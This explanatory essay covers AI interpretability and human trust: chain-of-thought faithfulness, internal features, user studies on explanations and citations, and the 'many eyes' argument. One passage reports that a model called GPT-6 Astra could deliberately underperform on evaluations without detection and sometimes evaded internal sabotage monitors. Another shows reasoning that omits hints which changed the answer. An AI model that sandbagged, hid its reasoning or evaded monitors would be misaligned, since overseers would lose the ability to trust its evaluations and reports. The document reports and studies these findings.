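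A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each new piece depends on everything before it, including the model's own reasoning. If it writes "1,000 admissions fell to 700", it can use both numbers in the next line to work out a fall of 30 per cent. On a hard problem, the model may need these written steps to reach the right answer, and in that case readers can learn something from them about how it got there. But the model also does a great deal of computation to produce each piece, and none of that appears in the text. The written reasoning may therefore justify a conclusion that was already fixed, as Marchal and colleagues warned.

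*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the suggested option, a faithful account would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Unfaithful accounts tended to be longer than faithful ones, so readers can't treat a thorough explanation as a sign of honesty.

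Both models date from early 2025 and could answer many of the questions without writing out any steps. Written steps are probably more informative when a model needs them to answer. But the result is still relevant to the official's summary. If her colleague's instruction had mentioned that the department hoped to expand home visits, this could have influenced the conclusion without appearing in the reasoning.

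AI companies also use written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. A person or a second model, called a monitor, reads it for signs of deception or sabotage. Monitorability is how well this works. The reasoning does not have to be completely faithful, since it can leave out a lot and still reveal a plan. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way of watching AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

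In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what appeared in its reasoning and less likely to write anything incriminating there. On a measure of this control, Forkast gives scores of 16.1 per cent for Sol and 60.9 per cent for Astra. It describes the rise as an improvement, although it makes monitoring harder. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

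OpenAI added that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. The company had seen no evidence of hidden messages in innocent-looking reasoning, and in its alignment evaluations Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. That last result is reassuring only if the evaluations captured how the model normally behaves. Reading a model's reasoning is one way to find out whether it is behaving well just for the test, so when the reasoning becomes harder to monitor, good test results become somewhat harder to trust.

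Part of the dispute about Astra concerns its design. In a looped Transformer, the model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes the next piece of text, so it can do more computation without producing any text. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies following OpenAI's example and taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

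A non-specialist who reads a chain of thought has to trust that the text influenced the answer, and that the company is showing her all of it rather than an edited summary. She can still use it to find assumptions to check. If it contains the line "assume the two winters were similar", she can look up the weather, whether or not that line influenced the answer. If she finds nothing wrong with the reasoning, however, she has learned very little about the answer.

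### Features, and what people write about them

Researchers can also bypass the text and study the network's internal activity. While the model processes a passage, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Many researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. If *z* is the list of activations and *v* is the direction for a concept, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results, which gives

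$$v^{\top} z = v_1 z_1 + v_2 z_2 + \dots + v_d z_d$$

A large total means that the concept, or feature, is strongly active. To find out what a feature represents, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and look for something they have in common. Then they change the feature's strength and see whether the output changes as expected. Without this step, they would know only that the feature tends to accompany a topic, not whether the model uses it.

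In principle, such an analysis could supply the line in the PROV record that was hardest to justify. Suppose a feature becomes active when the model reads about the comparison of two winters. If the model stops writing "30 per cent" whenever researchers suppress that feature, this is evidence that the figure came from the evaluation. An engineer who made this claim would be assuming that the feature represents what it seems to and that suppressing it did not disturb the model in other ways. The official could not check either assumption. She would also have to trust that the engineer had looked for other influences on the figure, since a network contains far more features than anyone can examine.

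A reader without technical training would probably never see the analysis, only a description such as "this feature responds to hospital admissions". Because there are so many features, researchers often have a language model write these labels. A label based on the twenty examples that activate a feature most strongly may be wrong for the weaker ones, which could include university admissions. A plain-language summary of an interpretability study can therefore be as unfaithful as a chain of thought, and a reader without the underlying data can't tell. Some features may not have a good name at all, a problem researchers encountered when they looked for new ideas inside a chess program.

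### A model with nothing to hide

A very simple model's formula is a complete account of how it reaches its predictions, so faithfulness is not a problem. If laypeople benefit from seeing inside a model, they should do so here. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether they do in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018).

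Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model. The simpler version of the model used two facts about each apartment:

$$\text{price} = b + \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet}$$

Here *b* is a fixed amount. A second version used six more facts, such as the distance to the subway, but its rounded predictions were the same for nearly all the apartments. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the prediction. Because the predictions were the same, the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to how they had presented the model.

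The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The rest had ten practice apartments and then twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were traps. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, although few buyers would pay that much.

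People who saw the two-fact formula were clearly better than others at guessing the model's predictions. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model. The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula corrected the model's inflated prediction less than people who did not. On the other trick apartment, which had two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction. People with no model estimated that apartment's price most accurately.

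The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, had much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and those who then saw a formula were no worse than the others at correcting its mistakes. The fourth, with 800 people, tested whether a warning would help. Half of them were told that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less than those who did not. With it, both groups corrected the model more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

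Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. Another explanation also fits the results. Someone who sees "$350,000 per bathroom" has a reason for the high price and may find it convincing, whereas someone who sees only the price has to ask whether it makes sense. The warning would help under either explanation.

The participants were laypeople doing one small task for a dollar or two, with a model far simpler than a chatbot, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the experiments do refute the assumption that showing people how a model works will help them notice its mistakes. Seeing the formula did help the researchers, who were looking for a weakness and had time to think. They designed the traps after noticing that it overvalued bathrooms. A note saying "this evaluation compares only two winters" would probably help the official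 more than any view of the model's activations.

### Learning from AlphaZero's chess

Interpretability could also help people learn something new. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), the AI researcher Evan Hubinger described how Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, would use machine learning as a microscope. Researchers would train a model on some part of the world and inspect it to see what it had learned, without letting it act. Olah credited much of the idea to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, and the name "microscope AI" to Nick Cammarata.

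Daniel Filan objected in a later review of the post that Go should have been an easy test. Players had learned a lot from watching strong Go programs, but as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about the game by looking inside one.

AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human chess concepts in its network, although AlphaZero had not been trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that humans did not have.

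AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of a game before it moves. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and a worse one from the same position, and recorded the activations at each step *t*. They then searched for a direction *v*, consisting mostly of zeros, that satisfied

$$v^{\top} z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v^{\top} z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

where *z*⁺ belongs to the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ to the worse one. Such a direction may stand for the idea behind AlphaZero's plan. They also looked for directions with the inequality reversed, because a plan can aim to prevent something.

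This produced a large number of candidates, many of them useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a candidate and tested it on new positions of the same kind, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then compared each remaining candidate with patterns in AlphaZero's games and in games between grandmasters, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better. That removed 27 per cent of the rest, so fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived.

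In one example, the natural move was to develop a bishop to a central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a small pawn move beside the enemy king. Several moves later it gave up its queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop together worth six, a sacrifice that works only because of that pawn move. The researchers found it hard to put such concepts into words without oversimplifying, and taught them through examples instead.

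The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve puzzles for three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for those concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
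| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, their scores rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for 13 concepts with these results. The gain would still be more than twice the standard error, but it is less certain than the published figure suggests.

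The study describes no human control group, so the grandmasters may have improved because the first round taught them to look for strange moves. The researchers raise this possibility themselves, but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. It is also unclear whether looking inside AlphaZero contributed anything to the lessons. A control group could have tested this by studying random positions from AlphaZero's games with its solutions, as chess players have long done with other programs. The researchers did make this comparison with weaker versions of AlphaZero, which learned much more from the selected positions than from random ones. They call the human part a proof of concept, and it is promising because players at this level have little left to learn from each other.

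The grandmasters did not have to trust the method much, because they could analyse each position and see whether the plan worked. The official cannot check a claim about home visits this way.

In Anthropic's enzyme discovery of September 2026, the researchers used Claude's internal signals to explain how it had recognised the repeated DNA. Nobody learned of the enzymes by inspecting the model, so this is not a scientific case of the same kind.

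### Whether laypeople need to understand the model

Some people who work on AI safety think that interpretability research can largely ignore laypeople, as long as the engineers who check a system can tell if it is pursuing the wrong goal. They argue that these engineers can learn to use difficult methods carefully, as a good statistician avoids mistakes that less careful users of the same test make, and that designing for everyone would make a hard problem harder. The apartment experiments give this view some support, since the formula helped the researchers find the model's weakness but made lay participants worse at noticing it.

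Others reply that the engineers may not be there when it matters. If a system keeps learning after release, earlier checks may no longer hold, and only its users will be able to notice that it has started making decisions for the wrong reasons. Users also know things that engineers don't. If somebody told the official what the figure was based on, she could see that the system had overlooked the closed ward.

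The public also needs a reason to believe the engineers. Filan thought the published evidence for interpretability was too thin to convince a reader who did not already defer to the optimistic researchers, and he was writing for a technically minded audience. If only a developer's own staff can interpret its models, everyone else has to take the company's word for what they found. Teaching laypeople to read activations would be a poor solution, but outside experts with enough access could check the developer's analysis. The official would then depend on those experts as Hardwig's layman depends on his expert.

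People disagree partly because they treat interpretability as one thing that a model either has or lacks. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that a regulator who wants to know why a bank refused someone a loan needs a different explanation from a programmer looking for a fault. The safety researchers are right that laypeople can do without the programmer's kind. The official needs answers to a few questions about her own summary, such as whether the 30 per cent came from the evaluation and whether the system often mistakes a mild winter for a successful programme. An engineer might use activations to answer the first question and would need a set of test cases to answer the second. The official doesn't need the activations, but she does need to know who the engineer works for and whether anyone else has repeated the analysis.

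## How usability and explanations affect trust, reliance and adoption

Designers of AI systems often hope that one improvement will bring two benefits. If a system is easy to use and people can understand its answers, they should be more willing to use it and should also use it better. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People who can see what supports an answer are better at judging whether it is right.
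2. They will then trust the system about as much as it deserves.
3. People accept answers, and keep using systems, according to how much they trust them.

Trust, reliance and adoption do not always go together, so researchers have to measure them separately. Someone may lose trust in a system and still accept its answers because she has no time to do anything else. Another person may trust it completely but never use it because her employer blocks it.

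Suppose the health official asks an AI system 100 questions, and it gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Her agency then adds a provenance record to every answer, and she asks another 100 questions of the same kind.

| | Without provenance | With provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers she accepts | 76 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong answers she accepts | 15 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong answers accepted) | 75% | 45% |
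| Wrongful rejection (share of right answers rejected) | 5% | 15% |
| Correct decisions in total | 81 of 100 | 79 of 100 |

With the records, she catches six more errors but also rejects eight more correct answers. If accepting a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the total harm changes from 15*c* + 4 to 9*c* + 12, so the records help if *c* is more than 8/6, or about 1.3. That is likely if accepting a wrong answer leads her to fund a useless programme, while rejecting a right one only takes her an afternoon of further reading.

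A questionnaire about trust would miss all of this. She might report less trust after seeing the records, but her decisions could have improved, worsened or stayed the same. The number of answers she accepts falls from 91 to 77, but that count would not show which ones she had stopped accepting. Neither measure would show whether she will still be using the system in six months if the records double the time she spends on each question.

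### References raise trust even when they are invented

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how the presentation of an AI-written answer affects trust. They showed 4,927 people, representative of the US adult population, answers to search questions on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccinations. The text came from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many search pages. Li and Aral kept the text the same and varied what appeared with it. Participants then rated the answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness.

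References raised people's trust in an answer and their stated willingness to share it with a friend. Invented references and broken links raised trust as much as valid references did. Participants could have discovered these faults by clicking the links, and those who saw references did click more and spend longer on the answers.

An explanation of how AI search works, in Google's own words, did not change trust on average, although it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. Coloured highlighting to show how confident the model was in each passage lowered trust, even when it marked some passages as high-confidence. People who trusted the answers more also spent less time on them.

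*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reported that even random citations increase trust, but its evidence is weaker than that claim. In the study, 303 people each typed ten questions into a website, which returned ChatGPT's answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some participants got random citations, which were web addresses taken from other people's questions. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. When the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar factors, valid citations added 0.39 points and random ones only about 0.13.

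Most participants couldn't have known that their citations were random, because the citations appeared as bare numbers and people had to move the mouse over a number to see the address. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, just under 10 per cent. Some of the difference between valid and random citations may therefore be due to chance, especially since the statistical analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people. The same flaw makes the overall effect of citations look more certain than it is, though Li and Aral's much larger experiment supports that effect.

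These results cast doubt on the second step of the argument. Cited pages often do not support the text that cites them, and readers trust an answer more when it has citations, even if they do not open the cited pages.

### Agreement with right and wrong answers

To measure reliance, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight yes-or-no or either-or questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. An AI system called Theta offered an answer to each question. The researchers had prepared these answers in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and made sure that half were right.

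Some answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, or both, and the rest came with neither. The explanations gave reasons for the answer and were not meant to describe what had happened inside the model.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final answers right, AI right 50% of the time | Final answers right, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
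| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations made people agree more with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers is high in the first row because, in the questions chosen, the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible than the right one.

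The last two columns are calculated from the agreement rates. People do best with sources alone if the AI is right half the time, but they do better with an explanation as well if it is right 90 per cent of the time, because the extra right answers they accept outnumber the extra wrong ones. The two designs do equally well when the AI is right about 57 per cent of the time. These figures assume that people would treat a more accurate AI in the same way, which Kim and colleagues did not test. They still show that the best design depends on how accurate the system is, and that a design which leads to more right answers overall can also lead people to accept more of the AI's wrong answers.

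Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with 70 per cent of the self-contradictory answers and 83 per cent of the consistent wrong ones. With only three self-contradictory explanations, something else about those questions might explain part of the difference. It is still worrying that most people accepted an answer when the evidence against it was in the same paragraph.

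The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Participants opened at least one in 26 per cent of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a source still reached the right answer only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who did not. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this gap may reflect differences between the people who clicked and those who did not.

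### How often people open a source

People probably check more in a study than they would at home. In an earlier part of their research, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. These participants, who knew that a researcher was interested in how they reached their answers, opened sources far more often, at a rate of 64 per cent.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed browsing data shared by 900 US adults. The data covered nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked on a source inside the summary in 1 per cent of visits, as Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links* reported. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary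 and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. The Decoder's headline refers to 1 per cent of users, but Pew counted visits, and one person can account for many of them.

The summaries probably did not cause all of that second difference. Li and Aral ran more than 11,000 searches in seven countries and found that Google showed a summary for 49 per cent of questions but only 4 per cent of searches for a particular website. People looking for their bank's website already intend to click on a link, whereas an answer may be enough for people who ask a question. The 1 per cent figure is a better guide to how rarely people check, although many of these searches must have been too trivial to be worth checking. A design that depends on every reader opening the sources will leave most answers unchecked.

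### PaperTrail: less trust, but no more editing

A better display might make checking quicker. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits an AI system's answer and its source papers into separate claims and matches them. The interface marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support. It also lists claims in the papers that the answer omits, which ordinary citation checking cannot reveal.

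The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two texts of about 300 words that Google's Gemini had written about four papers on Mars exploration. One text compared the four papers, and the other defended one of them against possible criticism. Participants could ask an AI system questions as they worked, and the researchers suggested spending about 20 minutes on each text. Each participant used PaperTrail for one text and an interface with ordinary citations for the other. In the ordinary interface, clicking on a highlighted sentence opened the matching passage in the paper. The researchers randomized which interface came first but always gave the two texts in the same order.

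As a measure of reliance, the researchers calculated how much of the original draft survived:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of word changes}}{\text{number of words in the longer version}}$$

The similarity score is based on the fewest word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the draft into the edited text, after common words such as "the" are removed from both. If the draft has 150 remaining words, the edited version has 160 and 40 changes are needed, the score is 1 − 40/160 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the participant changed nothing except, at most, common words.

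| Average | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Similarity to the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

Participants trusted the model less after using PaperTrail and found the interface harder to use, but showed no sign of editing more. With only 26 people, the study could have missed a small change.

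Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest several reasons. Learning an unfamiliar interface may have taken time that participants would otherwise have spent editing. More than half mentioned time pressure in their comments, and some complained that the system was slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The researchers also think PaperTrail may have increased trust for some people and reduced it for others, so the average would hide these changes. Participants might also have left the text alone because they expected PaperTrail to warn them of any serious problem.

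With ordinary citations, people who trusted the model more tended to edit less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail, trust and editing were almost unrelated (0.06). Participants using PaperTrail may have been responding more to the particular claims on the screen and less to their general opinion of the model, but correlations from 26 people are too unstable to establish this.

The similarity score is also a poor measure of whether people relied on the draft appropriately. Correcting one false number in a text of 150 counted words still gives a score of 0.99, even if that was the only change needed, while rewriting every sentence for style and leaving the false number in place gives a much lower score. The researchers did not assess the quality of the edited texts, so we don't know whether PaperTrail helped people remove errors or whether their lower trust was justified. The study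 does undermine the third step of the argument, because trust fell clearly without a measurable change in behaviour.

The participants were also much better equipped than the official, since all of them worked in research and all but two had an advanced degree. The results exclude 12 others who finished the study, some because they rushed through it without using the interface or typed gibberish, although such people would still be making decisions in an ordinary office.

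### Why people take up a system

The best-known theory of technology adoption in the workplace is the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis proposed in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (1989). According to the model, whether people take up a system depends largely on how far they believe it would improve their performance at work (perceived usefulness) and how far they believe using it would be free of effort (perceived ease of use).

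Davis tested questionnaires on perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use with 112 IBM employees and 40 business students. Among the employees, usefulness correlated at 0.63 with self-reported use of a program, and ease of use correlated at 0.45. Among the students, the correlations with expected use were 0.85 and 0.59. Ease of use seemed to matter mainly because easier programs are also more useful. Davis relied on these reports and predictions and did not log actual use.

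Interpretability is not a separate factor in this model, but it could affect both beliefs. An official who has to defend a figure before a committee will find an answer more useful if she can trace it. But the extra detail may take more effort to use, as PaperTrail's lower usability score suggests. Making a system more understandable can therefore make it less usable, even though people often recommend the two together.

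Giving people some control can make them more willing to use an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict students' test scores and paid them for accuracy. Participants first chose between using their own predictions and those of a statistical model they knew to be imperfect. Just under half chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. About 70 per cent chose it when they could adjust each prediction slightly, and it made little difference whether they could change it by up to ten percentile points or only two.

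The participants made a real choice with money at stake, but it was a single decision in an experiment, not months of use at work. A small amount of control changed their minds, even though they learned nothing new about how the model worked. Their predictions improved because the model was more accurate than they were and the limits on their control stopped them from making its advice worse. An official who can freely rewrite an AI summary has no such limits to prevent harmful changes.

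Disclosing the use of AI can also reduce trust in the person who used it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI for a task. The people judged included professors, managers and analysts. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but it fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI. The experiments measured trust in the person who used AI, so they don't show that anyone used it less. But they suggest that an official may be tempted to use AI without mentioning it, which would leave the next reader with an incomplete provenance record.

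Researchers' accounts suggest that traceability affects which tasks they will give to AI. In Gautam and Choi's *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 15 researchers, mostly doctoral students, thought aloud while exploring literature with AI tools. Nine were concerned that they could not tell where the information came from or why the tool had selected it. One said he could not use such a tool for some studies because he would not be able to report which databases it had searched.

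Gautam and Choi conclude that participants could not adopt AI outputs that needed a proper source, because the outputs were not traceable. But ten of the 15 participants still found AI useful for organising papers, summarising and other supporting tasks. The lack of traceability seems to have limited what participants used the tools for, but not stopped them from using the tools. The evidence is what people said and did in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, and nobody recorded whether they used the tools afterwards.

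### Evidence from a hospital and a child protection hotline

Two studies of AI in workplaces help fill this gap, though both concern systems that classify or predict rather than write text. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. The departments used AI tools to help detect breast cancer, detect lung cancer and estimate the age of children's bones. In all three, the tools' results often conflicted with the radiologists' judgments and came without explanations, which left the radiologists less certain.

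Only one department regularly took the AI results into account in its final decisions. Its radiologists had developed ways of questioning a result and relating it to what they could see for themselves, and they put in the time to do so. In the other two, the tools had little influence on decisions. A survey of hospitals would have counted all three as adopters. The study supports the view that opacity can stop professionals from relying on a system, but the successful department overcame this by checking the results, without a more interpretable tool.

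*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a hotline for reports of child maltreatment. A computer model gave each case a risk score, but because of a technical fault, some of the scores workers saw were wrong. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They did not know about the fault and could not see inside the model, but they had the caller's account and official records. This is probably why they noticed that some scores did not fit.

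### Interpretability against speed, convenience and orders

Opaque AI systems have not struggled to find users, which suggests that understanding a system is not the main reason people adopt it. Of the 26 NASA researchers, 21 said they used language models daily or weekly, although several harshly criticized the quality of the text in the study. Their average trust in the model was close to the middle of the scale. They presumably keep using such tools to save time, which counts as usefulness in the acceptance model.

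People sometimes use an AI system without having decided to adopt it. Google puts AI summaries at the top of its results, and in Li and Aral's sample they appeared for 42 per cent of searches from the United States. According to Slashdot, 58 per cent of the people in Pew's study made at least one search in March 2025 that produced a summary. Most of them had probably just typed a question into their usual search engine.

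Employers can also decide whether workers use a system. *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model* (Venkatesh and Davis, 2000) followed 156 workers as four organisations introduced new software, which was voluntary in two of them and compulsory in the other two. The views of people important to the workers directly affected their intention to use the software only where use was compulsory. These were conventional programs, but an official whose department has bought an AI system and expects her to use it is in much the same position as the workers who had to use the software.

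So interpretability is not necessary for widespread adoption. It may still increase adoption where people are accountable for their sources, as the researcher who could not name the databases suggested. Testing this would require offering people two equally fast and accurate systems that differ in interpretability and recording which one they keep using. None of the studies described here did that.

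Whether higher adoption is a good result depends on how well people would have decided without the AI, as well as on how well they rely on it. In the example of the 100 questions, the official made 81 correct decisions using the AI without provenance records, although she accepted three quarters of its mistakes. If she would have made only 70 correct decisions on her own, the AI helped her. But if she would otherwise have consulted an epidemiologist and got 85 right, it made her decisions worse, and its convenience would be a concern because it encouraged her to stop asking.

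When many organisations adopt the same AI system, their mistakes also become more alike. If forty officials accept the same false figure from it, comparing their decisions will not reveal the error.

Before buying an AI system, an agency could give its staff a hundred answers, twenty of them known to be wrong, and record which ones they accept, how long they take and how well a similar group does without AI. Surveying staff on whether they found the system clear and trustworthy would be cheaper, but it could not show whether their decisions had improved.

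## The "many eyes" argument and the conditions it needs

If the official accepts a wrong answer from an AI system, it may do little harm as long as somebody else notices the mistake in time. The many-eyes argument, which comes from software development, is a reason to hope that somebody will. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) tried to explain why Linux worked so well, although several thousand part-time programmers around the world had built this operating system over the internet. He contrasted two styles of development. In the cathedral style, a small group builds a program in private and releases it when it seems finished. In the bazaar style, developers release unfinished versions all the time and let anyone try them and suggest changes. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, sometimes released more than one version a day in the early 1990s.

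Raymond summed up the advantage of the bazaar in what he called Linus's Law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." A bug is an error in a program, and a shallow one is easy to find and fix. His more careful version, in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, is that if a project has a large enough base of co-developers and beta-testers (people who try out unfinished versions), "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". This version allows for exceptions and applies only to projects that have already attracted a lot of people.

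Raymond offered Linux itself as evidence for the law. He argued that if the law were false, a system that complex should at some point have collapsed under undiscovered bugs. The blog post *Linus's Bystanders* calls this proof a *reductio ad absurdum*. The argument is weak because Linux might have succeeded for other reasons, and Raymond himself credited Torvalds with "a sixth sense for avoiding bugs".

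Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka many eyes make all bugs shallow* (2006) points out that the longer version does not mention reading code. Beta-testers can find bugs just by running the program. *Shallow bugs versus reported bugs* notes that an obscure open-source program may have several people reading its code but few users to run into its faults, while a popular closed program has many users but few people reading its code. Users notice when a program crashes, but the official could copy a false figure from AI-written text into a budget paper and use it for years without any sign that it was wrong. For text, the argument therefore has to depend mostly on people who go looking for errors.

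### Six conditions

For extra people to reduce the number of errors, six things have to be true:

1. People outside the group that produced the material have access to it.
2. Some of them look at it.
3. They are competent to recognise an error.
4. Their blind spots differ, so that one person sees what another misses.
5. They report what they find.
6. Somebody fixes it.

Raymond had reasons to think that Linux met these conditions. Its contributors had chosen to work on it, and anyone who had used the software, learned how it worked and produced a plausible fix was likely to be competent. They also approached problems with different tools and habits, so a bug that baffled one contributor could be easy for another. In his first draft of the law, Raymond wrote that every problem would be "transparent to somebody". Torvalds objected that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who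 understands and fixes it, and that finding it is harder. The person who finds the problem therefore usually has to report it to someone who can fix it.

Raymond also thought that many more people can usefully debug a program than write one. If 50 programmers all have to coordinate with one another, 1,225 pairs (50 × 49/2) may need to talk. If 50 people look for bugs and report to one coordinator, there are only 50 such pairs. But the coordinator has to read every report, including the mistaken ones.

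Getting the correction to users is part of fixing an error. Plus Magazine's *Open wide* describes a mathematical model in which users find bugs with one probability and programmers fix them with another. In the model, open and closed software differ only in how often users receive the corrected version. Users with an old version waste effort on bugs that programmers have already fixed. Something similar could happen with an AI-written summary, because correcting the copy on a website doesn't correct the copies that the forty officials have already saved.

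### The chance that somebody finds an error

Suppose that *n* reviewers examine a text independently, and each has a probability *p* of finding a particular error. Each misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so they all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

$$P(\text{found}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 50, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent. Fifty reviewers who each miss 19 out of 20 errors would together find nearly all of them, which explains much of the argument's appeal.

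The result depends on the reviewers having different blind spots. If 40 per cent of the errors are invisible to every reviewer, 50 reviewers find only 55 per cent of all errors (0.6 × 92), and adding more reviewers cannot raise the figure above 60 per cent. An error may be invisible because nobody published the data that would reveal it, or because all the reviewers learned the same mistaken rule. Fifty runs of the same AI checker would probably share more blind spots than fifty people would.

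Errors needn't be completely invisible to cause trouble. Suppose each reviewer has a 9 per cent chance of finding any of the easier half of the errors and a 1 per cent chance of finding any of the harder half. The average is still 5 per cent, but the reviewers make much slower progress:

| Number of reviewers | Every error has a 5% chance | Half have 9%, half have 1% | 40% are invisible, the rest have 5% |
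|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| 50 | 92% | 69% | 55% |
| 200 | over 99% | 93% | 60% |

The first reviewers find the easy errors, and later reviewers find the same ones again. Using the average number of errors one reviewer finds in the formula would therefore overestimate how many a crowd will find.

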